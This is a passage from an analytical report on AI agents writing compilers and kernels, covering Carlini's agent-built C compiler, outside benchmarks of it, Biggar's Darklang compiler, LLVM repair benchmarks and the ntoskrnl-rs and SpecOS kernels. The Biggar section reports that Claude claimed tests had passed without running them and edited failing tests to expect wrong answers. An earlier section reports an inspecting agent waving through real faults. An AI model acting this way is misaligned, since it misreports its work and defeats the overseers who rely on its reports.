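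Luu, McCarthy and Sumner all defend, or at least practise, a modest version of the view that people needn't read AI-generated code. In their version, skilled people still build and watch the checks. Their projects can't support the bolder view that this work doesn't need experienced people either, because every project had experienced people doing it.

### The argument from the trend

The case that judgement can be dispensed with depends mostly on how quickly models have stopped needing particular kinds of help. Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic argued in March 2026 that every part of a harness reflects an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and that these assumptions go out of date.

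His harness for building whole applications had three such parts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early when its working memory seemed to be running out, so the harness periodically started a fresh agent with a summary of the work. Opus 4.5 mostly stopped doing this, so he removed the restarts. He had also divided the work into short stages and had each one inspected. Opus 4.6 could build coherently for over two hours without the stages, so he removed them too and kept one round of inspection at the end of the build. An earlier harness had required the user to provide a detailed specification. He replaced that requirement with a planning agent, which turned one sentence about a retro game maker into a specification with 16 features.

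The planning agent matters most here because it took over a task that people keep under the other two views. But a game maker is an easy case, since many different sets of features would be acceptable and a user can see within minutes whether the result is any good. SkyWalking's metric names, by contrast, had to match what existing users relied on, so a planner couldn't make them up.

Inspection also remained useful. In a music application that took about four hours and $124 to build, the inspecting agent found a record button that switched on and off without recording anything. Rajasekaran had needed several rounds to make the agent strict enough. At first it would find a real problem, dismiss it as minor and approve the work. He read its logs for judgements he disagreed with and changed its instructions, so the standard it applied was still his. He expects harness work to move to harder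 problems as models improve, rather than shrink.

Lopopolo's experience is also mixed evidence. When his team returned from the winter holiday and began using GPT-5.2, output rose from about 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day to between five and ten, with no other change to the repository. The next model was less likely to wait for slow commands, so the team had to rework its build system to make builds finish within a minute. In April he still spent most of his time on the hardest restructuring and on turning new product ideas into prototypes, but he expected models to improve at both.

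The trend is a strong reason to doubt that any list of things agents can't do will stay accurate, including Luu's and Regehr's, which date from the first half of 2026. It is a weaker reason to expect that agents will eventually be able to do everything on the list. The needs that disappeared showed up within a single run, so engineers could tell when a new model no longer had them. It takes much longer to find out whether an architecture survives five years of changes.

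### Where the three views part

Together with the view that engineers must understand the work they direct, these positions disagree on five points that evidence could settle.

1. How far unattended work gets. Those who insist on understanding expect a long run without a person to produce something that works once and then resists change. The SkyWalking maintainer would expect it to drift from the plan at the first serious obstacle. The argument from the trend predicts that each new model will get further with the same preparation.

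2. How much depends on training data. For the sceptics, it decides where an agent can be trusted. OpenAI's team treated it as something to plan around, and favoured well-established technologies partly because models had seen more of them. If the no-reading view is right, good checks should make up for unfamiliarity, since the agent can keep trying until it passes.

3. Who supplies the requirements. The first two views both give this job to people, although the design-and-testing view allows them to supply boundaries and acceptance tests and leave the details open. Rajasekaran's planner suggests that a model can do more of it. The important cases are those where a wrong guess is costly and nobody would notice it quickly.

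4. Whether anyone can check the result without expert reading. Luu says yes, given enough well-directed testing. The SkyWalking maintainer says no for a project that has to stay maintainable, and Regehr's answer depends on whether a tool can measure the property in question.

5. Whether the director's experience changes the result. The OpenAI, SkyWalking and Bun projects have the same limitation as Kurtzer's kernel, since experienced engineers directed all of them. Settling this point requires people of differing experience to direct the same model on the same task.

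## C compilers written by AI agents

Carlini's C compiler is among the agent-written programs that outsiders have examined most closely. Carlini published his account on 5 February 2026, Anthropic released the source code with its full history, and several people checked the claims within days.

### Sixteen agents in a loop

Carlini asked for a compiler written from scratch in Rust that could stand in for GCC, optimise its output, support several kinds of processor and compile the Linux kernel. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on it for two weeks. In nearly 2,000 sessions they read 2 billion tokens (fragments of words) and wrote 140 million, at a cost of just under $20,000. They produced about 100,000 lines of Rust, which works out at some 1,400 written tokens per finished line. A line of code takes perhaps 10 or 20 tokens, so nearly all of what they wrote was reasoning, commands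 and discarded attempts.

The compiler can build a version of Linux 6.9 that boots on x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It also compiles large programs such as the database PostgreSQL and the video tool FFmpeg, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture" tests. The agents had no internet access, so Carlini calls the compiler a clean-room implementation, though critics dispute the term because the model had trained on existing compilers.

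A coding agent normally stops at some point and waits for a person. Carlini prevented this with a script of a few lines that starts a new session whenever the last one ends. Every session gets the same instructions to break the problem into small pieces, track the current piece, work out what to do next and continue until the compiler is perfect. The script never ends by itself, although one agent accidentally stopped its own loop by killing the program that ran it. The agents also had to keep progress files for later sessions.

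The harness used a simple lock to stop two agents from doing the same job. An agent that wanted to work on "if" statements, for example, first added a file called parse_if_statement.txt to a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the version-control system forced the second to choose another. When an agent finished, it merged its work with the other agents' and deleted the file. No agent managed the others, and each usually picked the next most obvious problem. Carlini gave a few agents standing jobs, such as merging duplicate code or criticising the design from a Rust programmer's point of view.

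He also had to adapt the tests to the model's weaknesses. Long test output fills up a model's working memory, so the harness printed a few lines and put the rest in log files. The agents could not track time and could spend hours running tests, so a fast mode ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent ran the same sample every time, so it could detect when it had broken something, and the samples differed between agents so that together they covered far more of the tests.

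### Finding one bad file among thousands

At first the work was easy to divide. The test suites contained many separate failures, and each agent could take one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent worked on compiling a different open-source program. The kernel was harder to divide because compiling it is one enormous task. All sixteen agents hit the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's changes, so they achieved no more than one agent would have.

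Carlini's solution was to compile most of the kernel with GCC, which he could trust, and only the remaining files with the new compiler. Suppose a kernel has 4,096 source files and the new compiler gets exactly one of them wrong. The first build uses the new compiler for 2,048 files and GCC for the rest. If the kernel fails to boot, the problem file is among those 2,048, and if it boots, the problem file is among the others. Each build halves the number of possible files, and because 4,096 is 2 to the power 12, the twelfth build leaves one. Checking the files one at a time could take 4,095 builds.

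The method also gave the agents different work. Suppose 40 of the 4,096 files are bad and each agent compiles its own random 100 with the new compiler. Each agent's 100 then includes about one bad file on average, usually a different one for each agent.

Halving breaks down when a fault needs two files together. Suppose the kernel allows each task 16 KB of stack, the scratch memory that functions use while they run, and a function in file A calls one in file B. Each function needs 1 KB when compiled by GCC and 9 KB when compiled by the new compiler. The kernel runs if the new compiler handles only one of the files, because the two functions then need 10 KB, but it crashes if the new compiler handles both, because they need 18 KB. About half the time, the first split puts A and B in different halves, and the kernel then boots whichever half the new compiler handles. The search rules out the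 files it tested after every successful boot, so it will usually end by identifying a file that has nothing to do with the crash.

Carlini found such pairs with delta debugging, which starts with a failing set of files and removes files from it. A simple version splits the 4,096 files into quarters and compiles one quarter at a time with GCC. If the kernel still crashes, neither A nor B was in that quarter, so GCC can keep compiling it. A and B are in at most two of the quarters, so each round removes at least half the files. After eleven rounds of up to four builds each, only A and B remain.

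### What Carlini supplied

Carlini wrote none of the compiler's code, but he supplied a good deal else:

- the goal and a few design choices, such as static single assignment (SSA), an internal form of the program in which each variable receives a value only once, which makes optimisation easier
- compiler test suites, and scripts that build real open-source programs and check the results
- new tests for mistakes that he saw the agents making
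- the comparison with GCC and the search for pairs of files
- automatic checks against regressions, which he added near the end of the project

In Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), an experienced compiler writer guessed that people had also specified in detail how the compiler's stages should fit together. Carlini gives the agents more credit, saying he named some features without explaining how to build them.

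A novice could have supplied some of this. Compiler test suites are public, and SSA is textbook material that the model could have suggested. Regression checks are ordinary practice, though even Carlini tightened his only after the agents had started breaking things frequently. The GCC comparison looks the hardest for a beginner. It required noticing that 16 agents were working without making progress, understanding why, and knowing that files from two compilers can be combined in one kernel because both compilers follow the same conventions for calling functions and laying out data. That probably takes an experienced engineer, but perhaps not a compiler specialist. Carlini works on AI safeguards and used to test companies' security. The project had no comparison run with a novice in charge, and no agent whose job was to notice a stall, so it doesn't show whether his experience was necessary.

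### The faults Carlini reported

An x86 processor starts up in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux limits the code for this stage to 32 KB. The agents' compiler could produce correct 16-bit code, but only in a roundabout form that exceeded 60 KB. It therefore uses GCC to compile this code, and Carlini describes this as cheating. The compiler does not need GCC for this stage on ARM or RISC-V.

The last parts the agents built were the assembler, which turns processor instructions from text into binary, and the linker, which joins compiled files into one program. Both were still buggy, and Carlini's demonstration video used GCC's versions instead. He also reported that the compiled programs ran less efficiently than those GCC produced with all its optimisations switched off. Changes to the compiler still frequently broke features that had worked before, and Carlini judged that it had nearly reached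 the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do.

Carlini had set the same task for earlier models in the Claude 4 series. The first ones could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not build any large real program. Carlini's account stops at Opus 4.6, and outsiders measured the compiler that model wrote, so these results don't show the limits of the stronger models Anthropic has released since.

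### What outsiders measured

*CCC vs GCC* (2026) describes an attempt to build Linux 6.9 for x86 with the agents' compiler three days after the release. The compiler accepted all 2,844 C files without an error, but linking failed with 40,784 errors because the compiler had written some of the kernel's internal tables incorrectly. Carlini's kernel did boot, and the most likely explanation is that his demonstration used GCC's assembler and linker. If so, the x86 kernel depended on GCC for more than its 16-bit code.

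In the same test, the compiler also compiled the database SQLite, which gave the right answers but ran extremely slowly. A benchmark of 42 operations took 2 hours and 6 minutes, 737 times as long as the 10.3 seconds it took when GCC compiled SQLite without optimisation. A single query accounted for about 98% of the time. The other 41 operations took two to three minutes in total, roughly 12 to 18 times as long as with GCC.

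The slow query, which looks for rows of one table that are missing from another, took 7,432 seconds in SQLite compiled with CCC and 0.047 seconds in SQLite compiled with GCC. *CCC vs GCC* explains that wasteful memory use makes each step about four times slower, that poor use of the processor's cache adds another factor of two or three, and that these slowdowns compound over a billion steps. This can't be right, because if every step takes 12 times as long, the whole query also takes 12 times as long. The GCC version can't have performed a billion steps in 0.047 seconds either, because no processor core is that fast. More likely, the two versions did different amounts of work. SQLite can answer such a query by looking up each value in a sorted table, and a miscompiled function may have stopped it from doing so. That would be a correctness bug in the compiler that slows the query without changing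 its answer, so a test that only compares answers would miss it.

Other programs fared much better. In *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler*, Gnanasekaran found that a simulator built with Claude's compiler ran 12% faster than when GCC compiled it without optimisation, contrary to Carlini's general statement, but 2.76 times slower than when GCC optimised it. The broadest speed test is in Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, an April Fools' article that praises the compiler in jest but reports real measurements. On the eight programs in a standard benchmark set that are written purely in C, performance was on average more than 70% lower than with GCC. One of the eight crashed consistently on an Arm processor.

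Much of the slowness comes from poor use of registers, the few very fast storage slots inside a processor. *Evaluating Claude’s C Compiler Against GCC* (2026) compiled a function that adds two numbers. The numbers arrive in registers, and optimised GCC adds them there and returns. The agents' compiler first copies both to memory and then reads them back. Some of its optimisations have no effect. Shape of Code found code in the compiler for avoiding repeated calculations, but the compiled programs repeated them anyway, and *CCC vs GCC* found that asking for more optimisation did not change the output.

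The results on correctness are mixed. *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* found that the compiler's results were identical to GCC's for memory layout, macros, function pointers and awkward floating-point values. Shape of Code tested rarely used features of C, which mostly worked. But the compiler failed to reject many invalid programs, such as ones that declare the same variable twice in the same scope. Shape of Code attributes this to the training data, which consists mainly of code that compiles. Carlini's checks could explain it just as well, because building SQLite and Linux, which contain no such errors, doesn't test whether a compiler would catch them.

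Regehr (2026) reports the most encouraging result. Regehr's research group makes Csmith and YARPGen, which generate random C programs to find miscompilations, where the compiler silently produces a program that does the wrong thing. An early test reported on the project's GitHub page had found 14 miscompilations in 101 Csmith programs and 5 in 101 YARPGen programs. Regehr ran YARPGen, cut each failing program down to a few lines, and asked OpenAI's Codex to fix the bug and add a test. Most of the bugs were basic mistakes about C's number types. For example, converting -8 to an unsigned 32-bit number in C gives 4,294,967,288, but the compiler could still treat the result as -8.

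After 11 fixes, about 200,000 new YARPGen programs produced no miscompilations. About 200,000 Csmith programs produced none either, which is stronger evidence because Codex had worked only from YARPGen's failures. If the tests are independent, no failures in 200,000 means the failure rate on such programs is very probably below 1 in 60,000.

This is hard to reconcile with pron's description of the code as unsalvageable. Regehr is not a Rust programmer, and the only help he gave Codex was the shortened programs and two reference compilers. However, he fixed bugs without adding features, and his tools cover only part of C. He also doesn't know whether the fixes are good code: "I don't care to try to understand a vibe coded C compiler." He used his expertise in the checks. He had helped build the tools, and he noticed when Codex went wrong over an invalid test program.

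### Lattner's review

Chris Lattner published a review of the compiler's source code and history on 18 February. He called it a "competent textbook implementation", like something a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project. The first major commit (a saved set of changes) laid out the basic architecture, and the compiler's internal representation of programs closely resembled LLVM's. He was impressed that the agents had kept many subsystems working together, since earlier AI tools had mostly written single functions.

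Lattner also found three kinds of fault. The optimiser reads back the assembly text the compiler has already produced instead of working on the structured internal form. The parser, which analyses the code's grammar, handles errors poorly. And the compiler apparently can't process the operating system's header files, which declare the functions that programs may call, so the agents hard-coded the parts their tests needed. Lattner considered the last fault the most serious because it suggests that the compiler will not work well beyond its tests. The project's first bug report supports this view. *CCC vs GCC* recounts that the "hello world" example from the project's instructions failed on fresh Linux installations because the compiler could not find two standard headers.

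Regehr's result suggests otherwise. He had thought it quite possible that the compiler was too specialised for its original tests ever to handle C in general, but after 11 fixes it could handle his random programs. But those programs test the language much more than the system's headers, so both men could be right.

Lattner concluded that AI coding automates implementation, which makes design and stewardship more important. He saw "nothing novel" in the compiler. He argued that models do well where success can be measured, but nobody can write a test suite for an idea that does not exist yet. He expects engineers at his company, Modular, to understand AI-written code as deeply as code they write by hand.

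Lattner's review is better evidence about this compiler than about how people and agents should divide the work. Carlini had asked for a GCC-compatible compiler with a conventional internal form, so the project didn't test whether agents can invent anything. The agents also did most of the architectural work, which is part of what Lattner now wants people to concentrate on. He could fairly reply that the agents took a standard architecture and then departed from it in the optimiser, where the tests didn't require them to follow it.

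### A compiler built with a specialist in charge

Over the Christmas break of 2025, Paul Biggar directed up to four Claude agents as they wrote a compiler for Darklang, a language he had worked on since 2016. In *I wrote a full optimizing compiler in a week with AI*, he says he had a working compiler after about a week and a sturdier one after two. He estimates that writing it himself would have taken two years of full-time work. Biggar has a doctorate in compilers, has worked on GCC, and co-wrote a book on SSA.

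Biggar usually asked for a feature in a sentence or less. Claude studied the code and proposed a plan, and Biggar corrected its assumptions or asked for a different approach. Claude wrote every line. Biggar doesn't know ARM64 assembly, the language the compiler outputs, and couldn't say what some of the optimisations do.

The compiled programs executed 3.89 times as many instructions as equivalent Rust programs, close to the figure for OCaml, a similar language with a mature compiler. This is an instruction count from a simulator rather than a measure of running time, and only 13 of the 21 benchmark programs ran. Biggar considers the compiler well short of production quality.

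Claude repeatedly told him that tests had passed when it had not run them, and sometimes changed a failing test to expect the wrong answer. He had also told it to report errors properly instead of crashing, but it filled in default values, so a piece of data of unknown type became an integer and caused a failure much later. Any inattentive supervisor would have missed most of these problems, which an ordinary programmer could have dealt with.

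Biggar's specialist knowledge clearly mattered in one case. A compiler can assign registers better while the program is still in SSA form. Biggar thought his compiler did this, so he was puzzled when the benchmarks didn't improve. Claude had mishandled a merge and restored an old step that removed the SSA form too early. Fixing this improved the benchmarks by about 15% on average. All the programs had been giving correct answers, so someone who did not expect an improvement would have had no reason to look for the fault.

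Biggar's compiler handles registers much better than Carlini's, but the projects differed in too many other ways to credit Biggar for this. Darklang is a smaller language to compile than C with all of GCC's extensions, and Carlini's checks mainly rewarded compiling existing software. Biggar had also tried leaving agents to work in loops, but they kept moving on to other problems and not returning. That was before Opus 4.6 came out, and Carlini's script restarted his agents with the same instructions every session.

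### Repairing a compiler that people rely on

Most compiler engineers maintain existing compilers. *LLVM-Bench* (Tian, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) tests models on this kind of work, using 423 problems that LLVM's developers had already solved, three-quarters of them bugs. The model receives the problem report and the source code, and its patch has to pass the whole LLVM test suite, including new tests for that problem. LLVM has about 53 million lines of code, compared with about 0.9 million in the largest project in SWE-bench, a common benchmark built from Python software.

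Tian and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Flash, running in the SWE-agent harness, resolved 78% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the common benchmark, but only 4.26% of the LLVM problems. They call this their best configuration, although in their own results another model, Grok Code Fast 1, resolved 10.87% of the LLVM problems in the same harness. They resolved 21.99% by pooling the patches from all 12 combinations of agent and model, discarding those that did not build and having a model choose among the rest.

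These low scores are weaker evidence of poor compiler knowledge than they seem. Nearly two-thirds of the incorrect patches could not be applied to LLVM's source code, and at least half of the rest did not compile. In two-thirds of the 36 setups, the model received some files and wrote a patch without being able to run anything. The agents could run commands, but they had at most 50 steps to find their way around a huge project. Failures did get more common as the work got harder. On average, the setups resolved about 3.7% of bug reports but only 0.9% of feature requests.

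Tian and colleagues did not test the strongest models. For example, they cite a score of 85.8% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.8 but did not run it on LLVM. They doubt that stronger models would change their conclusions, because Gemini's high score on the common benchmark did not carry over to LLVM. The improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 on Carlini's task is a reason to be careful with that prediction.

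In *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) present llvm-harness, a set of tools that lets an agent reproduce a bug, pause LLVM while it runs to inspect its state, and check for optimisations that change a program's meaning. They collected 334 bugs in LLVM's optimiser and tested agents on the 229 most recent. With these tools, a general-purpose agent did best with DeepSeek V3.2, producing patches that passed the tests for 38% of the bugs. Without them, its success rate fell by more than a third. A second agent, which the team designed using their own experience of repairing LLVM, reached 52% with GPT-5. As with Carlini's tests, much of the expertise went into building the harness before the agent started work.

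The team then asked active LLVM developers to review every patch that had passed the tests. Counting only patches the developers considered valid, every model fixed fewer than 21% of the bugs with either agent. For GPT-5, this means the developers rejected at least roughly three in five of the patches that had passed. Even when LLVM developers wrote the patches for these bugs themselves, reviewers accepted fewer than half of the first submissions without asking for further fixes.

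Naur's compiler story suggests a test in which people who know a compiler judge whether a newcomer's change fits it, and the review comes close to that. The 2025 models in it mostly failed. Codex's 11 fixes to Carlini's compiler had no such review. They passed hundreds of thousands of random tests, but nobody yet knows whether they will make the compiler harder to extend.

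## Operating systems written by AI agents, and who supplies the requirements

Carlini's agents could compare their compiler with GCC whenever they were unsure what it should do. Someone who wants a new kernel often has no such reference, so somebody has to decide how it should behave. Two kernels from 2026 look like a test of how much of that behaviour a person must write down. Matt Suiche gave an agent two short sentences, while researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University gave one about 8,000 lines of specification. Both kernels boot, but neither design was new, so the two cases are less different than they seem.

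### A Windows-style kernel from two sentences

Suiche called the project ntoskrnl-rs, after the file that contains the Windows NT kernel. Windows NT is the ancestor of all current versions of Windows. The written goal was "Write a compatible ntoskrnl in rust. Modern, well documented/commented." An AI assistant narrates the account and calls Suiche "my human", so its praise for the model's reasoning is one AI's opinion of another. The timings and counts come from the session's transcript.

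The agent, running Claude Fable 5, began by listing seven tasks for itself. The list followed the divisions of Microsoft's kernel, starting with basic data types and ending with the code that manages processes and devices. The agent wrote about 5,100 lines of Rust in 38 minutes of active work. After about 35 minutes, it first booted the kernel in QEMU, a program that imitates a computer, and all 14 of the kernel's self-tests passed.

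The agent also corrected some subtle mistakes. A hardware timer regularly interrupts the processor so that the kernel can switch threads, and the hardware holds back further timer interrupts until the kernel acknowledges the current one. The agent noticed that the kernel had to acknowledge the interrupt before switching threads, because otherwise the interrupts could stop and the new thread might keep the processor indefinitely. Suiche says that quick tests outside the emulator exposed this bug and the shared-variable bug before the first boot.

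Suiche reports that the agent produced about 407,000 tokens, almost all of them code. But at 10 to 20 tokens per line, the 5,100 lines of code would account for about 100,000 at most, so the rest were probably reasoning. Even so, the total is only about 80 tokens per finished line, compared with 1,400 for Carlini's compiler. The agent planned well and needed few corrections, but it only had to pass 14 tests that the model had written itself, whereas Carlini's agents had to pass GCC's tests and build Linux.

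One of those tests checked that a sleeping thread stayed asleep for at least the requested time. Another wrote to the null device, which discards its input, and checked that it accepted every byte. No test ran a Windows program, because the core couldn't run programs. It had no user mode, the restricted processor mode that stops ordinary programs from interfering with the kernel. Its threads and scheduler existed only to run the self-tests, so a successful boot was very weak evidence that anyone could trust the core.

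Getting the kernel to run real programs took another eight days. In that time, a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, used 7,491 turns, wrote about 7,400 lines in new files and made about 1,290 edits. The kernel could then load some unmodified Windows drivers and run a few of Microsoft's console tools, such as sort.exe. Neither of Suiche's posts describes the instructions he gave during those days, so the 38-minute core is much better evidence of what a short request can achieve than the later system.

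### How Windows programs filled in the requirements

Many of the later requirements came from Microsoft's programs. A Windows program contains a list of the functions it needs from the system. Suiche (2026), in *A Windows Kernel in a Browser Tab*, explains that the kernel gives each missing function a stand-in that returns zero, and prints the function's name in the boot log. A developer reads the log and implements the function the program needs next, which lets the program run a little further. In this way, whoami.exe, which prints the current user's name, went from crashing at startup to printing the right name.

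The log gives a function's name but not what the function should do. Console programs, for instance, call GetFileType to check whether their output goes to the screen, to a file or through a pipe to another program. If the function returns "unknown", a program may behave as if it can't write any output. Getting these return values right took a good deal of debugging.

Twinkle reports in *A Windows Kernel in a Browser Tab, Part I* that by July the kernel had 67 self-tests but still couldn't run "dir | sort", which sends a list of files to a sorting program. Part of the cause was that the kernel kept a single table of handles, the small numbers Windows programs use to refer to open files and pipes, while Windows keeps a separate table for every process. When one program started another, a handle the new program had just opened could get the same number as one end of the pipe between them.

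Separate tables are a publicly documented part of NT's design, and the goal was a compatible kernel. The kernel still departed from that design, which caused no visible trouble until two programs had to share a pipe. A short request can therefore point to the right design without ensuring that the agent follows it.

Suiche's project also produced a small emulator, which imitates an x86 processor, to run the kernel in a web browser, and its testing shows how much a reference helps. Twinkle describes a test that runs a real program one instruction at a time and compares the results with those of QEMU's processor code. The test revealed that the emulator lacked a standard instruction for reversing byte order. A similar test for the kernel would make the same calls on the kernel and on real Windows and compare the results, which would probably have caught the GetFileType fault immediately.

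### Writing a specification that an agent can follow

The other kernel grew out of an experiment with file systems, the part of an operating system that organises stored data into files and folders. In *Sharpen the Spec, Cut the Code*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2025) studied all 3,157 changes to Ext4, a widely used Linux file system, over about 20 years. Only 5.1% of the changes added features, while 82.4% fixed bugs or tidied the code. One feature took nine changes to add and about 80 more to repair and maintain. The team therefore wanted developers to edit a specification and have a model regenerate the affected code. They called this method SysSpec and used it to build a file system, SpecFS.

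The specification has three parts. The functional part states what must be true before and after each function runs, and any invariants. The modular part lists what each module relies on from other modules and what it guarantees to them. The concurrency part states which locks a function needs and which it holds when it finishes. All three use structured English instead of formal logic, so no tool can prove that the code obeys them, but the wording is exact. For example, the specification states that after a write, the size of a file is the larger of its old size and the position where the new data ends. A vaguer instruction, such as "update the size if necessary", would leave the agent to work out that rule.

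One module creates a new file or folder. Its functional specification requires a valid path and name. If the module succeeds, a new inode (the record that describes a file) exists, the target folder has an entry for it, and the function returns 0. If it fails, it returns −1. The root folder's existence is an invariant, so the code doesn't need to check for it.

The modular specification lets the function use a few others without seeing their code. One follows the path to the target folder, another checks whether the folder can accept the new name, and a third adds the entry. The concurrency specification then sets these rules:

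- The path function needs the starting folder to be locked. If it finds the target, it returns with only the target locked, and otherwise it returns with nothing locked.
- The name check needs the target to be locked. It keeps the lock if the name is acceptable and releases it if not.
- The module as a whole starts and finishes with no locks held.

The code follows almost mechanically. The function locks the root folder and looks for the target. If there is no target, it returns −1 without unlocking anything, because the path function has already released its lock. If the name check fails, it also returns −1 without unlocking anything. Otherwise it creates the inode, adds the entry, unlocks the folder and returns 0.

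An agent told only that the path function "returns the target folder or nothing" would have to guess which code releases the lock after a failure. A wrong guess might unlock a folder that another program had just locked. The mistake would do no harm until two programs used the file system at once, so most tests would miss it.

In the simplified version that Liu and colleagues print, even this specification doesn't cover what happens if there is no memory left for the new inode, and neither does the code. The full version may cover it, but only if somebody thought to include it.

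### The same model with more and less specification

Liu and colleagues also tested the requirements claim directly. They divided SpecFS into 45 modules, five of which had to handle several threads at once, and used DeepSeek V3.1 to generate them. With only the functional specification, the model got 30% or 40% of the 40 simpler modules right (the paper gives both figures) and none of the five threaded ones. With the modular specification added, it got all 40 simpler modules right but still none of the threaded ones. With the concurrency specification, it got four of the five threaded modules right, and a further round of automated checking fixed the last.

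This is good evidence that the missing details mattered to DeepSeek V3.1, but that model dates from 2025. In June 2026, Fable 5 wrote a scheduler with locks from a two-sentence goal, although nobody had tested those locks thoroughly. Newer models may be able to work out more of the concurrency rules themselves.

The specification also drew on AtomFS, a file system that researchers had already formally verified. SpecFS follows its design and reuses some conditions from its proof. The generated code, about 4,300 lines of C, passed 690 of 754 standard tests, and the team attributes the 64 failures to features they hadn't implemented. SpecFS keeps its files in memory and doesn't deal with crashes, so its specification doesn't have to define what must survive if the power fails halfway through a write, which is one of the hardest questions for a file system.

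### SpecOS and its four agents

The same research group then applied the method to a whole operating system. *OSFOUNDRY* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a harness that keeps one shared specification throughout a project, and SpecOS, an operating system built with that harness. The group kept the three parts of the specification and added a plan for each task, which states the goals, what the agents must leave alone, which files they may change, and how to tell when they have finished.

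One of their examples concerns a limited pool of labels that Linux programs can attach to network traffic. All programs on a machine share the pool, even those in groups that are supposed to be isolated from one another. The plan is meant to stop one group from using up the pool. It forbids new settings and interface changes, and limits the work to two files. It also requires the kernel to check for space and add a label under a single lock, so that two programs can't both take the last place, as the two processors did with page 812.

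The harness divides the work among four agents. The specification agent reads any existing code and questions the developer until both agree on what the change should do, then writes the plan and the specification. The implementation agent writes the code, boots the system in QEMU, runs the tests and fixes what fails. The review agent looks for ordinary programming mistakes and kernel-specific bugs, using a shared collection of notes on operating systems. The refinement agent revises the plan or specification, but never the code, to address the review agent's findings and the developer's comments. The revisions then go back to the implementation agent.

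SpecOS reimplements xv6, a small teaching system from MIT that is itself a modern version of an early Unix. The specification agent translated xv6's source code into the 8,000-line specification, so no person had to write it from scratch or invent the system it described. A developer answered the agent's questions about unclear behaviour and design choices, then inspected the result.

The team then froze the specification, and the implementation agent turned it into 259 modules with about 13,000 lines of C. The result boots, runs xv6's standard programs and passes all 70 of xv6's functional tests. These tests are stronger evidence than those in Suiche's kernel, because the model being tested didn't write them.

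| | ntoskrnl-rs, 38-minute core | SpecOS |
|---|---|---|
| What a person supplied | A goal of two sentences | Answers to an agent's questions, and a check of the specification |
| Source of the design | Windows NT | xv6 |
| Code | About 5,100 lines of Rust | About 13,000 lines of C |
| Tests passed | 14, written by the model | 70, from xv6 |
| Programs it could run | None | xv6's standard programs |

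Zhang and colleagues also asked GPT-5.4 to judge whether each module did the same thing as the original. All 259 modules passed when GPT-5.4 or Qwen3.6-Plus wrote the code, and 90.3% passed when a much smaller Qwen model did. Every model did worse when given an ordinary description of each module, even when the team added the original source code of the modules it depended on.

GPT-5.4 judged its own work in one of these comparisons, but the source of the specification is a bigger problem. An agent wrote it by reading xv6, the same code that the judge used as the right answer. A close match shows that little was lost in going from code to specification and back to code, which is a real achievement for a whole operating system. But it doesn't help much in judging whether anyone could have written the specification without xv6.

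The sizes are also relevant to the objection, raised again in March 2026 on the programming blog Haskell for all, that a complete specification is as hard to write as code. SpecOS needed about six lines of specification for every ten lines of C. For a new system, deciding what to put in those six lines could take longer than writing the ten. Liu and colleagues did find that specifications saved time when they gave two programming tasks to four graduate students. A difficult file-renaming function took 13 hours to write by hand and 2.4 hours with a specification, but four students are too few for a reliable estimate.

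### Adding windows and speed

The changes made to SpecOS once it was running are closer to new design. xv6 has only a text console, and the team asked for a graphical interface. A developer and the specification agent worked out the requirements together, and the agents then added a display driver, a way for programs to share memory, a service that combines windows into one picture, and a library for applications. The system ran a game and a graphical terminal, and still passed the xv6 tests.

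Somebody had to decide, for instance, which program may draw on the screen. In SpecOS the kernel controls the display hardware and lets only the window service use it, so applications can't draw over one another. Other systems work in a similar way, so the agent may well have proposed this design. Zhang and colleagues don't say which decisions came from the developer and which from the agent, which would be the most useful thing to know here.

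Three other changes made SpecOS faster. The largest gain came from a better "fork", the operation that copies a running program. The original version copies all of the program's memory immediately. For a program with 32 MB of memory, that means copying 8,192 pages of 4 KB each, even if the copy immediately starts a different program and discards them all. The new version lets both programs share the pages and copies a page only when one of them changes it. Tests that fork and then start a different program ran 3.12 to 4.41 times as fast.

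A second change gave each processor its own list of free memory pages, so processors no longer waited for one shared lock. With four processors, this improved performance by 19.2%. A third change moved data through pipes in blocks instead of one byte at a time, which was 2.74 times as fast for the largest blocks. All three techniques are well known, and Linux has long used versions of them. The agents implemented them without breaking the existing tests, but the developers had asked for each one by name.

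### Eleven Linux bugs

xv6 is tiny compared with Linux, where much of what the code must do isn't written down in one place. Zhang and colleagues chose 11 bugs that Linux developers had fixed within the previous three months, all after the release of GPT-5.5. They gave OSFoundry and OpenAI's Codex the same model, the same starting code and the same description of each task. OSFoundry fixed nine of the bugs and Codex fixed five, which is where the paper's figure of 1.8 times the accuracy comes from.

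The two systems differed on only four bugs, and all four favoured the same system. That would happen about one time in eight if the systems were equally good. Also, a model judged the patches for which no test was available.

OSFoundry's written plan clearly made the difference in one of the four cases. Codex had to correct the position reported in an error message, but it also changed the kind of error, which OSFoundry's plan had ruled out. In another case, OSFoundry's first attempt contained the same mistake as Codex's, and the review agent found it. In a third, the shared notes on kernel programming supplied the rule that Codex had missed. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for the whole harness than for specifications in particular.

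The two bugs that neither system fixed correctly are more informative about requirements. One concerned NTFS, the Windows disk format. Each entry in one list begins with a fixed header and records where its name starts, which must be immediately after the header. Suppose the header takes 26 bytes and a damaged 60-byte entry lists byte 40 as the start of its name. OSFoundry's patch checked only that the name started inside the entry, so it would accept byte 40 and read the wrong data. The agent didn't work out the correct rule, which followed from how different parts of the code used the format.

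The other bug could make an update to a networking table restart forever. The agent's plan correctly required that the update be able to finish, but its specification used locks that couldn't guarantee this safely. In both cases, later agents followed an incomplete specification that another agent had written. The agents had no developer to question, so the experiment can't show whether a person would have supplied the missing rule, though an NTFS specialist probably would have.

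### What a public design supplies

In both kernels, people from an earlier project had already made most of the decisions. The short phrase "compatible ntoskrnl" refers to decades of Microsoft's choices about processes, handles and drivers. SpecOS inherited its choices from xv6. Kurtzer's kernel had an existing target too, since it had to run Linux programs.

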